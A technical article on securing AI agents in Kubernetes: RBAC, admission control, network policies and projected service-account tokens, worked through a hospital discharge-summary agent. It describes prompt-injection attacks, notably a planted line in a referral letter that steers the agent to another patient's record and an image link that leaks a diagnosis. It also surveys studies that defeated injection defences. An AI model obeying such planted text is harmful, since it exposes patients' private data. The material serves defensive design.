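# Kubernetes policy enforcement for AI workloads: admission control, identity tokens and permissions between services

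## How a Kubernetes cluster runs and governs AI workloads

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on many machines. Its users package each program in a container, a bundle of the program and the files it needs, and describe in writing what should run. Kubernetes then chooses a machine for each container, starts the container there, and restarts it if it fails. Engineers designed Kubernetes for ordinary web services, but many organisations now also run AI on it. In the summer of 2026, the Kubernetes project's blog described it as the default platform for AI and machine learning.

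An organisation that runs AI on a Kubernetes cluster must decide who may change what runs on the machines and which running programs may call which others. Policy enforcement means writing these decisions as rules that software applies to every request.

### Kinds of AI workload, and a hospital example

A workload is a program that runs on Kubernetes, in one copy or many. Each copy runs in a pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes deploys. A pod contains one or more containers that share a network address. A few kinds of workload are typical of AI.

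- A training job adjusts a model's parameters on a large body of data. It often spreads over many pods that have to start together, which is awkward for a system that traditionally placed pods one at a time. According to Network World's *Kubernetes 1.37 advances workload-aware scheduling and cluster networking* (2026), the August 2026 release extends the support for placing such a group all at once or not at all.
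- A model server holds a trained model in memory and answers requests with the model's output.
- An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and the tool to use.
- A tool server carries out actions for an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models.
- A code sandbox runs code that a model has written, with as little access to anything else as possible.

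Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor after a stay. It consists of seven workloads:

| Workload | What it does |
|---|---|
| Front end | Serves the web page where a hospital doctor requests a summary and edits the draft |
| Agent | Takes the request, works through the steps and assembles the draft |
| Model server | Runs the language model that the agent consults at each step |
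| Tool gateway | Sits between the agent and its tools; authenticates, authorises and logs each call |
| Records server | Reads patient records and saves drafts |
| Search index | Finds passages in the hospital's guidelines and earlier letters |
| Code sandbox | Runs short programs the model writes, such as a kidney-function calculation from lab values |

A doctor asks for a draft on one patient, and the front end passes the request to the agent. The agent sends it to the model server with a list of available tools. The model's reply names a next step, for instance fetching the lab results, and the agent sends that call to the tool gateway, which checks it and forwards it to the records server. The results go into the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until there is a draft for the doctor to correct and sign.

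### From a written specification to a running pod

A cluster is a set of machines that Kubernetes manages as one system, and each machine on which pods run is a node. A group of programs known as the control plane manages the nodes. At its front stands the API server, the component that receives every request to create, read, change or delete something in the cluster. To run the agent, a hospital engineer writes a specification like this one:

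```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: agent
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  replicas: 2
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: agent}
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: agent
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.hospital.example/agent:4.2
```

A Deployment is a standing order for a number of identical pods, here two. The `image` line names the packaged program. What happens next follows the division of labour in Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*:

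1. The engineer sends the file to the API server, which checks it and writes it to etcd, the cluster's database.
2. Controllers, which are background programs in the control plane, compare the stored orders with what is running. They find a Deployment that asks for two pods and has none, and send the API server requests to create them.
3. The scheduler picks a node for each new pod, weighing free capacity, hardware needs and other constraints. A model server that needs a graphics processor can only go to a node that has one.
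4. On the chosen node, a program named the kubelet has the container runtime start the containers. A network plugin gives the pod its address.

In the second step, the engineer has only asked for a Deployment, but the request that creates the pod comes from a controller with wide permissions. This arrangement is open to a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone gets a program with broader permissions than their own to act for them. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) describes a recent case. A flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which define pods that keep a fixed identity, let a user with certain write permissions in one namespace create a pod in another. The Kubernetes project rated the flaw medium severity and fixed it in its September patch releases.

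That flaw mattered because administrators rely on namespaces to keep teams and applications apart. A namespace is a named division of a cluster that can have its own permissions and rules. The hospital's assistant runs in `discharge`, and its billing software might run in `billing`.

The specification also names a service account, the identity Kubernetes gives to a workload as opposed to a person. By default, Kubernetes places a signed, short-lived token in the pod, which the workload can use to prove that identity to the API server. If the engineer leaves out the `serviceAccountName` line, the pod runs under the namespace's default account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, that account can do little more than look up which interfaces the API server offers. But if all seven workloads run under it, no rule based on service accounts can distinguish the code sandbox from the records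 server.

### The path of one API request

Suppose the engineer now sends the API server a changed Deployment to move the agent from version 4.2 to 4.3. The API server puts the request through a series of checks and rejects it if any of them fails.

| Step | What the check can read | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The HTTP request, typically its headers and the sender's certificate | A sender it cannot identify (error 401) |
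| Authorisation | The sender's name and groups, the verb, the kind of object, the namespace | An action that no rule permits (error 403) |
| Mutating admission | All of that, plus the content of the object | Any change it covers; it can also alter the object |
| Schema check | The object after those alterations | An object that breaks the format for its kind, such as a pod with no containers |
| Validating admission | The altered object, its sender and the action | Any change that breaks a local rule |
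| Storage | The finished object | Nothing on policy grounds; the API server writes the object to etcd |

The Kubernetes documentation's overview of API access puts the schema check after all of admission. The iximiuz Labs tutorial *Kubernetes* gives the more detailed order shown in the table and includes an exercise to demonstrate it. The reader submits a pod with two faults, an empty image name and a CPU request above the permitted limit. The error should be about the image, because the schema check runs before the validating rule on limits.

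For authorisation most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC): rules on which identity may use which verb on which kind of object. According to the guide *Kubernetes RBAC*, the major managed Kubernetes services switch it on by default. An administrator writes a Role, which lists permissions within one namespace, and a RoleBinding, which grants the Role to people, groups or service accounts. (A ClusterRole together with a ClusterRoleBinding does the same for the whole cluster.) This Role would allow the engineer's change:

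```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: discharge
  name: deployer
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "update", "patch"]
```

RBAC permissions are additive. RBAC has no deny rules, so an administrator who wants to withdraw a permission has to find every binding that grants it.

RBAC also cannot check an object's contents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes, gives the example of scaling. RBAC can let someone change the number of copies of a program, but it cannot also forbid them from setting that number to zero. The gap is more serious in the hospital, where the Role above lets the engineer update the agent's Deployment and does not prevent an update that changes `serviceAccountName` to the records server's account. The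 agent's pods would then start with the records server's identity. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* warns of this risk with the built-in `edit` role, whose holders can run pods as any service account in the namespace and so gain that account's API access.

Admission control checks the content of a request after authentication and authorisation. Mutating rules run first and may alter the object, for example by adding a label or a second container for logging. Validating rules then check the result but cannot change it. A validating rule could reject any Deployment in the `discharge` namespace that pairs the agent's image with another workload's service account. Some admission checks are compiled into the API server. Administrators add their own as policies that the API server evaluates itself or as webhooks, which are external services that it calls.

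When a cluster has several authorisation modules, a request needs approval from only one of them, but a single rejection during admission still stops it. An administrator can therefore add an admission rule that applies to everyone without first reviewing their permissions.

Admission control has two gaps even within the API server. It does not apply to requests to read objects (get, list or watch), according to the Kubernetes documentation on admission controllers. If the agent's service account has permission to list Secrets, the objects in which clusters keep passwords and keys, no admission rule can stop it, and the only remedy is to remove the permission. Admission control also does not apply a new rule to existing objects until someone updates them, so a pod that already breaks the rule keeps running, as iximiuz Labs point out.

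### Traffic between running pods

Once the seven workloads are running, almost nothing they do for the doctor passes through the API server. The front end connects directly to the agent, and the agent connects directly to the model server. Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking* describes a network model in which every pod has its own address in the cluster and can reach every other pod, on any node, unless someone has deliberately divided the network. Namespaces alone do not divide it, so a pod in `billing` can open a connection to a pod in `discharge`.

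A compromised pod with no RBAC permissions can still reach every service in the cluster if nobody enforces network rules, as *Kubernetes RBAC* notes. The code sandbox is the obvious worry because it runs programs that the model wrote. Such a program could try to open a connection straight to the records server, bypassing the tool gateway. The API server would receive no request, so it would apply no RBAC or admission rules, and its audit log would have no entry for the connection. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on the network between the two pods and on whether the records server requires callers to prove their identity.

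So a cluster poses two separate questions:

| | What may someone create or change in the cluster? | What may running pods send each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | An engineer replaces the agent's image | The code sandbox connects to the records server |
| Route | Through the API server | From pod to pod over the cluster's network |
| Controls | RBAC, admission control | Network policies, identity checks by the receiving service, the tool gateway |

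NetworkPolicy and ValidatingAdmissionPolicy are easy to confuse because of their names. Kubernetes' *Policies* lists both as kinds of policy, but the API server evaluates a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, while the network plugin enforces a NetworkPolicy, which specifies which pods may open connections to which addresses and ports. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, creating a NetworkPolicy has no effect if the plugin does not support it. The API server still accepts and stores the rule, so an administrator may see it listed in the cluster even though it provides no protection.

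The questions overlap in places. A NetworkPolicy is an object in the cluster, so RBAC and admission control determine who may create, loosen or delete it. Engineers can also reach a pod through the API server to open a command line inside a container or relay a connection, and those requests go through authorisation and admission. The assistant's ordinary traffic does not use these administrative tools.

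### What sets an agent apart

For most workloads, an engineer can answer the second question from the design. The front end calls the agent, the search index calls no other service, and these patterns stay the same from day to day. An agent's next call, however, depends on what the model returns. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a position paper from IBM's research laboratory, Steinder and Franke (2026) contrast services, which communicate along paths that engineers have laid out and validated, with agents, which choose their own calls as they run. The length and cost of a run are also unknown at the start. They conclude that nobody can declare an agent's permissions at deployment if the agent discovers and calls new interfaces according to its task.

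That conclusion holds better for an agent that can freely choose its tools than for the hospital's agent. The hospital agent's designers chose its tools, so they can list in advance every workload it needs to contact, but not which patient's record it will request or what arguments it will pass to a tool. An admission rule can confirm that the agent's pod runs the approved image, but the same image will make different calls when the model receives different text.

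Some of that text comes from strangers. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in material the model will read. For example, a referral letter in a patient's file might contain a line telling the agent to fetch another patient's record and copy it into the draft. The agent reads the letter as part of its job, the model treats the line as an instruction, and the agent requests the other record using its own valid identity. Podala Narasimha lists other places where instructions can be planted, including log lines, support tickets and tool servers' descriptions of their own tools.

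His design therefore assumes that an attacker whose injection succeeds chooses every later tool and every argument, and it requires each control to hold even then. He reports no measurements, so the paper gives no evidence of how well such controls work or how often injections succeed. The assumption is still a sensible basis for writing rules, because the hospital doesn't have to predict what the model will do. It also covers cases where there is no attacker and the model asks for the wrong patient's file by mistake.

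## Decide which workloads may call which

Network rules, identity checks and the tool gateway can each refuse a call between two workloads, but the hospital's engineers first have to decide which calls to refuse. If they decide separately for every tool, the rules will soon conflict. They can instead write one permission table and derive the later rules from it.

### Six permitted calls out of 42

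Each of the seven workloads could call the six others, which gives 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs. The order matters because a pair records which side opens the connection. The front end calls the agent, and the agent returns the draft on the same connection, so the agent never needs permission to call the front end.

To find the pairs the assistant needs, an engineer follows one request from start to finish and writes down every connection. A discharge summary takes six:

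| Caller | Called service | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Agent | Pass on the doctor's request and receive the draft |
| Agent | Model server | Get the next step or the next piece of text |
| Agent | Tool gateway | Request a tool call |
| Tool gateway | Records server | Read a patient's record or save a draft |
| Tool gateway | Search index | Find passages in guidelines and earlier letters |
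| Tool gateway | Code sandbox | Run a calculation |

The hospital refuses connections between every other pair of workloads, including some that look convenient. The code sandbox may not fetch lab values from the records server. The gateway can send the values along with the program, so code written by a model never needs a connection to patient records. The agent may not query the search index directly either, because the index holds earlier letters about patients as well as guidelines, and a direct connection would bypass the gateway's checks and log.

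Two more connections cross the edge of the cluster, one from doctors' browsers to the front end and one from the records server to the hospital's patient records database. No other workload may open a connection out of the cluster. The hospital can be this strict because it runs its own model. In Podala Narasimha's reference design, the agent calls a model provider outside the cluster, and he lists this channel as a remaining risk because sensitive data in the agent's context goes to the provider by design.

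The count excludes platform services such as DNS, which turns service names into addresses, because every workload uses them. These services need their own rules.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of workloads. Adding a job that loads new letters into the search index would raise the number of workloads from seven to eight and the number of pairs from 42 to 56. Since the hospital refuses calls by default, its engineers would only have to add rows for the calls the job needs.

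A row in the table specifies who may call a service, but not what the caller may ask for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there. For example, even if the gateway is allowed to call the records server, each call needs a separate check of which patient it concerns and which doctor it is made for.

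### The cost of a shared identity

A called service can apply the table only if it can tell its callers apart. If all seven workloads run under one service account, and each of the six called services accepts that account, then any of the other six workloads can call each of those services. This opens 6 × 6 = 36 pairs instead of six. Workloads still can't call the front end, because it accepts doctors and not workloads.

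| If an attacker takes over the ... | Services it can call under its own identity | Services it can call under the shared identity |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | 1 | 6 |
| Agent | 2 | 5 |
| Tool gateway | 3 | 5 |
| Model server | 0 | 5 |
| Records server | 0 | 5 |
| Search index | 0 | 5 |
| Code sandbox | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 36 |

The code sandbox gains the most dangerous access, because model-written code could now call the records server. Network rules might still block the connection, but if they didn't, the identity check would no longer stop the call.

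Sharing an account can do serious damage even between two workloads. If only the agent and the tool gateway share one, the number of open pairs rises from six to ten. Three of the four new pairs run directly from the agent to the records server, the search index and the code sandbox, so the agent could bypass the gateway entirely.

### What an attacker could do with the agent

Whether six pairs are few enough depends on the attacker. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, assumes the attacker fully controls the agent. He considers attackers who plant text, take over a tool server, or influence the code that the agent writes and runs, as well as an insider with few rights who uses the agent to exceed them.

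In his threat model, Podala Narasimha trusts the control plane, each node's kernel and container runtime, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider. He does not trust the model, the agent process, anything in the agent's context, retrieved content, code the model writes, or tool descriptions from servers outside an approved registry. His trust in the container runtime depends on how strongly the chosen runtime isolates a pod, because a flaw in the runtime could let code escape the sandbox.

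In the hospital, an attacker who controls the agent can therefore send any text to the model server and request any tool call from the gateway, but cannot call the records server directly. Security depends heavily on the gateway, which is the caller in three of the six permitted pairs. An attacker who also took over the gateway could use every tool, and the permission table would not prevent it.

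Podala Narasimha sorts the dangers into ten classes. He wrote for agents that administer clusters, so his examples concern actions such as deleting or scaling workloads. The hospital equivalents would be:

| Threat class | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack by planted text | A line in a referral letter leads the agent to request another patient's record |
| Tool misuse | The agent saves a draft in the wrong patient's file |
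| Confused deputy | A clerk gets the agent to fetch a record that the clerk may not open |
| Compromised tool supply chain | An update to the search index adds hidden instructions to its tool description |
| Code execution and escape | A program in the code sandbox exploits a flaw in the node's kernel |
| Theft of data or credentials | Lab results go to an outside address |
| Poisoned memory | Planted text enters the search index in an old letter and affects later drafts |
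| Runaway action | The agent repeats a failing call until the records server slows down |
| Spoofing between agents | Another department's agent poses as the hospital assistant's agent |
| Untraceable action | Nobody can establish which doctor's request led to a record being read |

The permission table helps most against theft and spoofing because it allows only one route out of the cluster and lists the callers that each service should accept. But most of the other threats can still occur over connections between the six permitted pairs. For example, a hijacked agent can request the wrong record over the same connections that an uncompromised agent uses.

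In his framework, at least two layers of control address each class, and at least one main control operates outside the agent process. This is a sensible design requirement, but he based the mapping on his own assessment rather than on measurements.

### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

Data theft through planted instructions needs a particular combination of permissions. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. His example is a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues (which anyone can file), access private code repositories and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed change to code).

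Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or the developers have to find another reliable check. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent may also change its permissions during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

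Filtering out the planted instructions may not be a reliable alternative. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) reports on an October 2025 study that supports his view. Its 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adjusting each attempt based on what had failed before. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Human participants in a contest defeated all 12. The study is a year old and newer defences may do better, but a hospital would need to see them withstand the same kind of test.

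The hospital's agent has all three properties. It reads letters from outside, has access to patient records, and saves drafts of letters that will leave the hospital. Without patient data it could not write a summary, and without the outside letters the summary might miss important history. The hospital can instead narrow the third property by giving the agent a tool that can create a draft but cannot overwrite a record or send a letter. The doctor's signature then serves as the human approval before anything goes to the family doctor.

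This is still not enough on a strict reading of Meta's rule, because saving the draft changes state before the doctor has approved anything. The gateway could hold the save request until the doctor approves the text, provided the agent cannot forge the approval.

Approval is also a weaker control than it appears. Meta cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. A doctor reviewing a draft would probably notice a stranger's lab results but might miss a changed dose.

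Some data could leave before the doctor approves the draft. Willison points out that a link or an image can carry stolen information. Suppose a planted instruction makes the model insert an image into the draft, with the patient's diagnosis in the image's web address. When the front end displays the draft, the doctor's browser loads the image and sends the diagnosis to the attacker's server. The browser runs outside the cluster, so the hospital's rule on outgoing connections doesn't apply to it. The front end should therefore display drafts as plain text.

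The hospital can also limit each session to one patient and have the gateway refuse requests for anyone else's record, so that a planted instruction in that patient's file can expose only that patient's data. Podala Narasimha proposes a more thorough separation, in which one agent reads untrusted text and a second agent plans actions without seeing the raw text. The second agent can still receive false information from the first, but the tools it calls should no longer be determined by planted text.

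Some pairs of properties can still be unsafe. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without access to private data. In the hospital, such an agent could add a false allergy to a file it cannot read. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the permissions its task requires.

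### What government agencies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on identity for agents but has not yet set requirements. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* proposes to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents inside an organisation. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth (which governs access through tokens) and SPIFFE (which gives workloads verifiable names).

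Much of the paper consists of questions for industry, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will do. Steinder and Franke raised the same difficulty.

NIST intends to produce a practice guide with an example built from commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) announces a November 2026 talk by Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors. It reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper and still describes the project as planned.

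More definite advice came on 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced a guide written jointly by six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains dozens of recommendations. Several bear directly on the permission table:

| The agencies' advice | How the hospital could apply it |
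|---|---|
| Give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates | Give all seven workloads separate identities, not only the agent |
| Authenticate calls between agents and services with mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity | Require it on all six permitted pairs |
| Keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any that are missing from it, and compare it with what is running | Keep the registry beside the permission table and check both against the cluster |
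| Decide on authorisation for each request at a central point | Have the gateway check every tool call |
| Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval | Make the doctor's signature a fixed step that the agent cannot skip |

The agencies illustrate the need for fresh access decisions with a hypothetical customer-support agent. Its operators grant it broad access at start-up, and it keeps relying on those stored decisions after an attacker compromises a scheduling component. The attacker can then use account-management functions and, because the network is poorly segmented, reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guide also warns that attackers can steal tokens when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods or share them among agents.

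The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which conflicts with the hospital's whole plan because patient records are sensitive. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. A hospital that wanted to follow their advice closely would start with invented patients, or with an assistant that only searches guidelines. If it then moves to real records, it should treat that as a departure from the advice, and a named person should accept the risk.

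## Give each workload an identity token and check it

A called service needs proof of who is calling before it can apply the permission table. The service account token is better proof than a network address, because the pod can attach the token to its calls and the called service can check the signature. A network address is poor proof because Kubernetes assigns a new one each time it replaces a pod.

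### From request to expiry

Kubernetes has issued such tokens for years, but the original kind was dangerous. *KEP-1205* (2019), the enhancement proposal behind the current kind, lists the faults. The old tokens never expired and had no intended recipient, so any service that received one could pose as the sender to any other service. The control plane also stored them in Secrets, so anyone who could read an account's Secrets could do anything that account could.

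The proposal introduced the TokenRequest API. A client asks the API server for a token with a stated audience (the service meant to accept it) and a stated lifetime, and can tie the token to an object such as a pod. Most programs never call this API themselves. An engineer lists the tokens in the pod's specification and the kubelet fetches them. The hospital's agent calls two services, so it gets two tokens:

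```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: agent
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  volumes:
  - name: tokens
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: model-server
          audience: model-server
          expirationSeconds: 600
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: tool-gateway
          audience: tool-gateway
          expirationSeconds: 600
  containers:
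  - name: agent
    image: registry.hospital.example/agent:4.3
    volumeMounts:
    - name: tokens
      mountPath: /var/run/secrets/tokens
      readOnly: true
```

1. Once the scheduler has assigned the pod to a node, that node's kubelet sends the API server one request per token.
2. The API server confirms that the pod runs on that node. A kubelet may request tokens only for its own pods, and an admission check requires it to tie each token to the pod.
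3. The API server signs the token with a private key. Anyone who copied this key could forge a token for any account in the cluster. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has had stable support for an external signer, which can keep the key in a hardware security module.
4. The kubelet writes the token to a file inside the pod. The agent reads the file and sends the token along with each call.
5. The kubelet fetches a replacement when the token has used up 80% of its lifetime or is 24 hours old. For a ten-minute token, the shortest that Kubernetes allows, that means every eight minutes. The agent has to reread the file, because a copy kept in memory soon expires.
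6. The token becomes invalid when it expires, or earlier if someone deletes the pod.

The second step limits what a kubelet can request, but an attacker who takes over a node can still get a token for every service account that has a pod there. If the records server and the code sandbox share a node, a program that escapes from the sandbox could obtain the records server's identity.

### The contents of a token

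The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format with a header, a set of fields known as claims, and a signature. The signature prevents undetected changes but doesn't hide anything, so whoever holds the token can read it. With invented values in the format shown in Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the agent's token for the gateway decodes to:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.hospital.example",
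  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:discharge:agent",
  "aud": ["tool-gateway"],
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "nbf": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364200,
  "jti": "3f0c7a52-91de-4b60-8a17-c2d95e6b4f08",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "discharge",
    "serviceaccount": {
      "name": "agent",
      "uid": "a4417c0e-5d2b-4e8f-b3a9-70c81f26d951"
    },
    "pod": {
      "name": "agent-6c9f7d5b84-x2kqm",
      "uid": "e85b20d7-13fa-4c96-9d04-6ab7f3c5182e"
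    },
    "node": {
      "name": "node-3",
      "uid": "0d6e93b1-c748-4fa5-8e12-95b3a07fd64c"
    }
  }
}
```

| Claim | Content | Use at the tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The cluster that signed the token | Accept only the hospital's own cluster |
| `sub` (subject) | The service account, with its namespace | Look up the caller in the permission table |
| `aud` (audience) | The service meant to accept the token | Refuse any token addressed to another service |
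| `iat`, `nbf`, `exp` | Time of issue, start and end of validity, in seconds since 1970; here 09:00 to 09:10 UTC on 7 October 2026 | Refuse the token outside this period |
| `pod` | The pod for which the kubelet requested the token | Tell the agent's two replicas apart |
| `node` | The machine on which that pod runs | Compare with other evidence of where the call came from |
| `jti` | An identifier unique to this token | Write it to the log |

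The `uid` values matter because names can be reused. If an engineer deletes the `agent` account and creates another with the same name, the new account has a new `uid`, and the API server rejects the old account's tokens.

The node and `jti` claims come from Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*. The node claim can expose a stolen token, because a service with its own evidence of which machine is calling can refuse a token that names a different one. The API server does not make this comparison, and when it checks a token tied to a pod, it does not verify that the node still exists.

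The `jti` claim, a unique identifier for each token, has been stable since version 1.32 and lets an administrator trace suspicious requests in the API server's audit log. The log records the identifier for the request that created the token and for every request made with it. The administrator can see which person or program requested the token, then trace the credential used for that request in the same way. Calls between pods don't appear in that log, so the gateway and the records server have to log the `jti` themselves if the hospital wants to trace a read of a patient's record.

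### Two ways to check a token

A called service can use the API server's TokenReview API to check a token. It submits the token with its own audience, and the response includes whether the token is valid and its account, pod, node and identifier. The service needs permission to create TokenReviews, which the built-in role `system:auth-delegator` grants.

The service can also check the signature itself. The cluster can publish its public keys at a web address, or an administrator can mount them in the pod as a file. An ordinary JWT library then verifies the signature, and the service compares the token's issuer, audience and times with what it expects.

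| | TokenReview | Local check |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A connection to the API server and a permission there | The cluster's public keys, kept up to date |
| If the API server is down | The check fails | The check still works |
| If someone has deleted the pod or the service account | The API server rejects the token | The service accepts the token until it expires |
| If a thief presents a copied token | Accepted while valid | Accepted while valid |
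| If the caller is genuine but not in the permission table | Accepted, unless the service compares the subject | Accepted, unless the service compares the subject |

A service that checks tokens locally can accept a deleted pod's token until the token expires, which is ten minutes at most with ten-minute tokens. A service that caches TokenReview answers to reduce load on the API server can likewise accept a deleted pod's token for as long as it keeps the answer.

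The hospital could reasonably use both methods. The records server should check tokens with the API server through TokenReview, because accepting a bad token there exposes patient data. A local check is safer for the code sandbox because it uses public keys, which aren't secret. To call TokenReview, the sandbox would need its own token for the API server, and model-written code might read that token.

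The gap in the fourth row is harder to close because a service account token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds a copy can use it. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends tying each credential to a private key that the caller must prove it holds. Where the platform can't do that, the draft advises shorter lifetimes, narrower audiences and network restrictions. The hospital also has to encrypt the connections, because anyone who can read the traffic can copy a token sent in clear text.

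### A valid token at the wrong service

Suppose an attacker has taken over the model server. The agent attaches a token to every request it sends there, so the attacker has a steady supply of genuine, unexpired tokens. The attacker sends one to the records server and asks for a patient's file. The records server submits this review:

```yaml
apiVersion: authentication.k8s.io/v1
kind: TokenReview
spec:
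  token: <the token from the call>
  audiences: ["records-server"]
```

The token's signature is genuine, its ten-minute lifetime has not expired, and the agent's pod still exists. But the token's audience is `model-server`, so the API server does not authenticate it for `records-server`, and the records server refuses the call.

Here a second check would also have stopped the attacker, because the token's subject is the agent and only the tool gateway may call the records server. The audience check matters more where the agent is a permitted caller:

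| Where the attacker sends the agent's token | Audience check | Check of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Records server | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tool gateway | Refuses | Accepts: the agent may call the gateway |
| API server | Refuses | Accepts: the attacker gets any RBAC permissions the agent has |

A developer can lose this protection by leaving out one line, the audience in the TokenReview. LearnKube's *Authentication between microservices using Kubernetes identities* (2026) shows two versions of the same pair of services. In the first, the calling service sends its pod's default token, and the data store submits a TokenReview without an audience. The API server then checks for its own audience, so default tokens pass. The data store still rejects other callers by checking the account name, but it receives tokens that it could use to call the API server. In the second version, the caller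 gets a separate ten-minute token with the audience `data-store`, and the data store specifies that audience in its TokenReview.

Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho turn both lessons into rules. A token for anything other than the Kubernetes API must not list the API server as an audience. Each token should have only one audience, because with two, either recipient could present it to the other. They recommend a web-style address as the audience instead of a short name. With the hospital's short names, a second `records-server` in another namespace would share the first one's audience, although short names are easier to read.

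### Mistakes that undo the scheme

If a pod's specification names no service account, the API server assigns the `default` account without an error, so several workloads can end up sharing it unnoticed. An admission rule that rejects `default` in the `discharge` namespace would catch this at deployment.

Kubernetes mounts its default token even in pods that never call the API server, unless the pod or its service account sets `automountServiceAccountToken` to false. Of the seven workloads, only those that call TokenReview need it. Leaving the token mounted is riskier for an agent than for ordinary software. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that attackers often get credentials through the application, for instance by manipulating a file path. If the hospital gave its agent a tool for reading local files, a planted instruction could make the agent read a token and copy it into a draft.

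#### Tokens that never expire

Before version 1.24, Kubernetes automatically created a Secret with a permanent token for each service account, and administrators can still create such Secrets by hand. A cluster that has gone through several upgrades may contain both kinds. This command lists them:

```
kubectl get secrets -A --field-selector type=kubernetes.io/service-account-token
```

A cleaner in the control plane invalidates an automatically created token after a year without use and deletes it after another year. It skips tokens that a pod mounts, that administrators created by hand, or that are still in use, even by an attacker. The hospital itself should therefore delete the Secrets that hold these tokens once it has moved everything that uses them to projected tokens.

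#### The one-year extension

*Managing Service Accounts* lists the default token's lifetime as one hour, and the kubelet replaces the token about every 48 minutes. But the sample token that Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho print expires exactly 365 days after it was issued. Its `warnafter` claim is set to 3,607 seconds after issue.

*KEP-1205* explains the difference. Older programs read their token once at start-up and would have failed when it expired. Kubernetes' developers therefore chose an unusual lifetime, a little over an hour, for the tokens it mounts by default. When the API server receives a request for exactly that lifetime, it issues a token valid for a year but reports a lifetime of only an hour to the client. This doesn't affect programs that reload their token on time, but a stolen copy can work against the API server for up to a year, as long as the pod still exists.

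The setting behind this, `--service-account-extend-token-expiration`, was meant for a transition that began in 2021. Kubernetes' *kube apiserver* reference for version 1.35 and openSUSE's manual page for version 1.36 still list it as on by default. An administrator on 1.37 should check the value before relying on it. The setting also overrides the cluster's maximum token lifetime. An audit check from the security company Tenable advises turning it off.

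Before doing so, the hospital should check the metric `serviceaccount_stale_tokens_total`, which counts uses of tokens that programs should already have replaced, because the change would break any program still using them. The extension does not affect the agent's two tokens, because the engineer requested a ten-minute lifetime for them.

A cluster's maximum token lifetime also needs attention. According to Red Hat's feature request *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, defaults to a maximum of 2³² seconds, about 136 years. Users can create such long-lived tokens with one command, and the cluster keeps no list of them.

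#### Rights that amount to someone else's identity

People as well as kubelets can call the TokenRequest API. Anyone with `create` permission on `serviceaccounts/token` in the `discharge` namespace can request a token for the tool gateway's account, with the audience `records-server`, and use it to read patient records. The token is genuine, so no receiving service can detect the misuse. If a deployment tool needs this permission, an administrator can limit the RBAC rule to specific service accounts.

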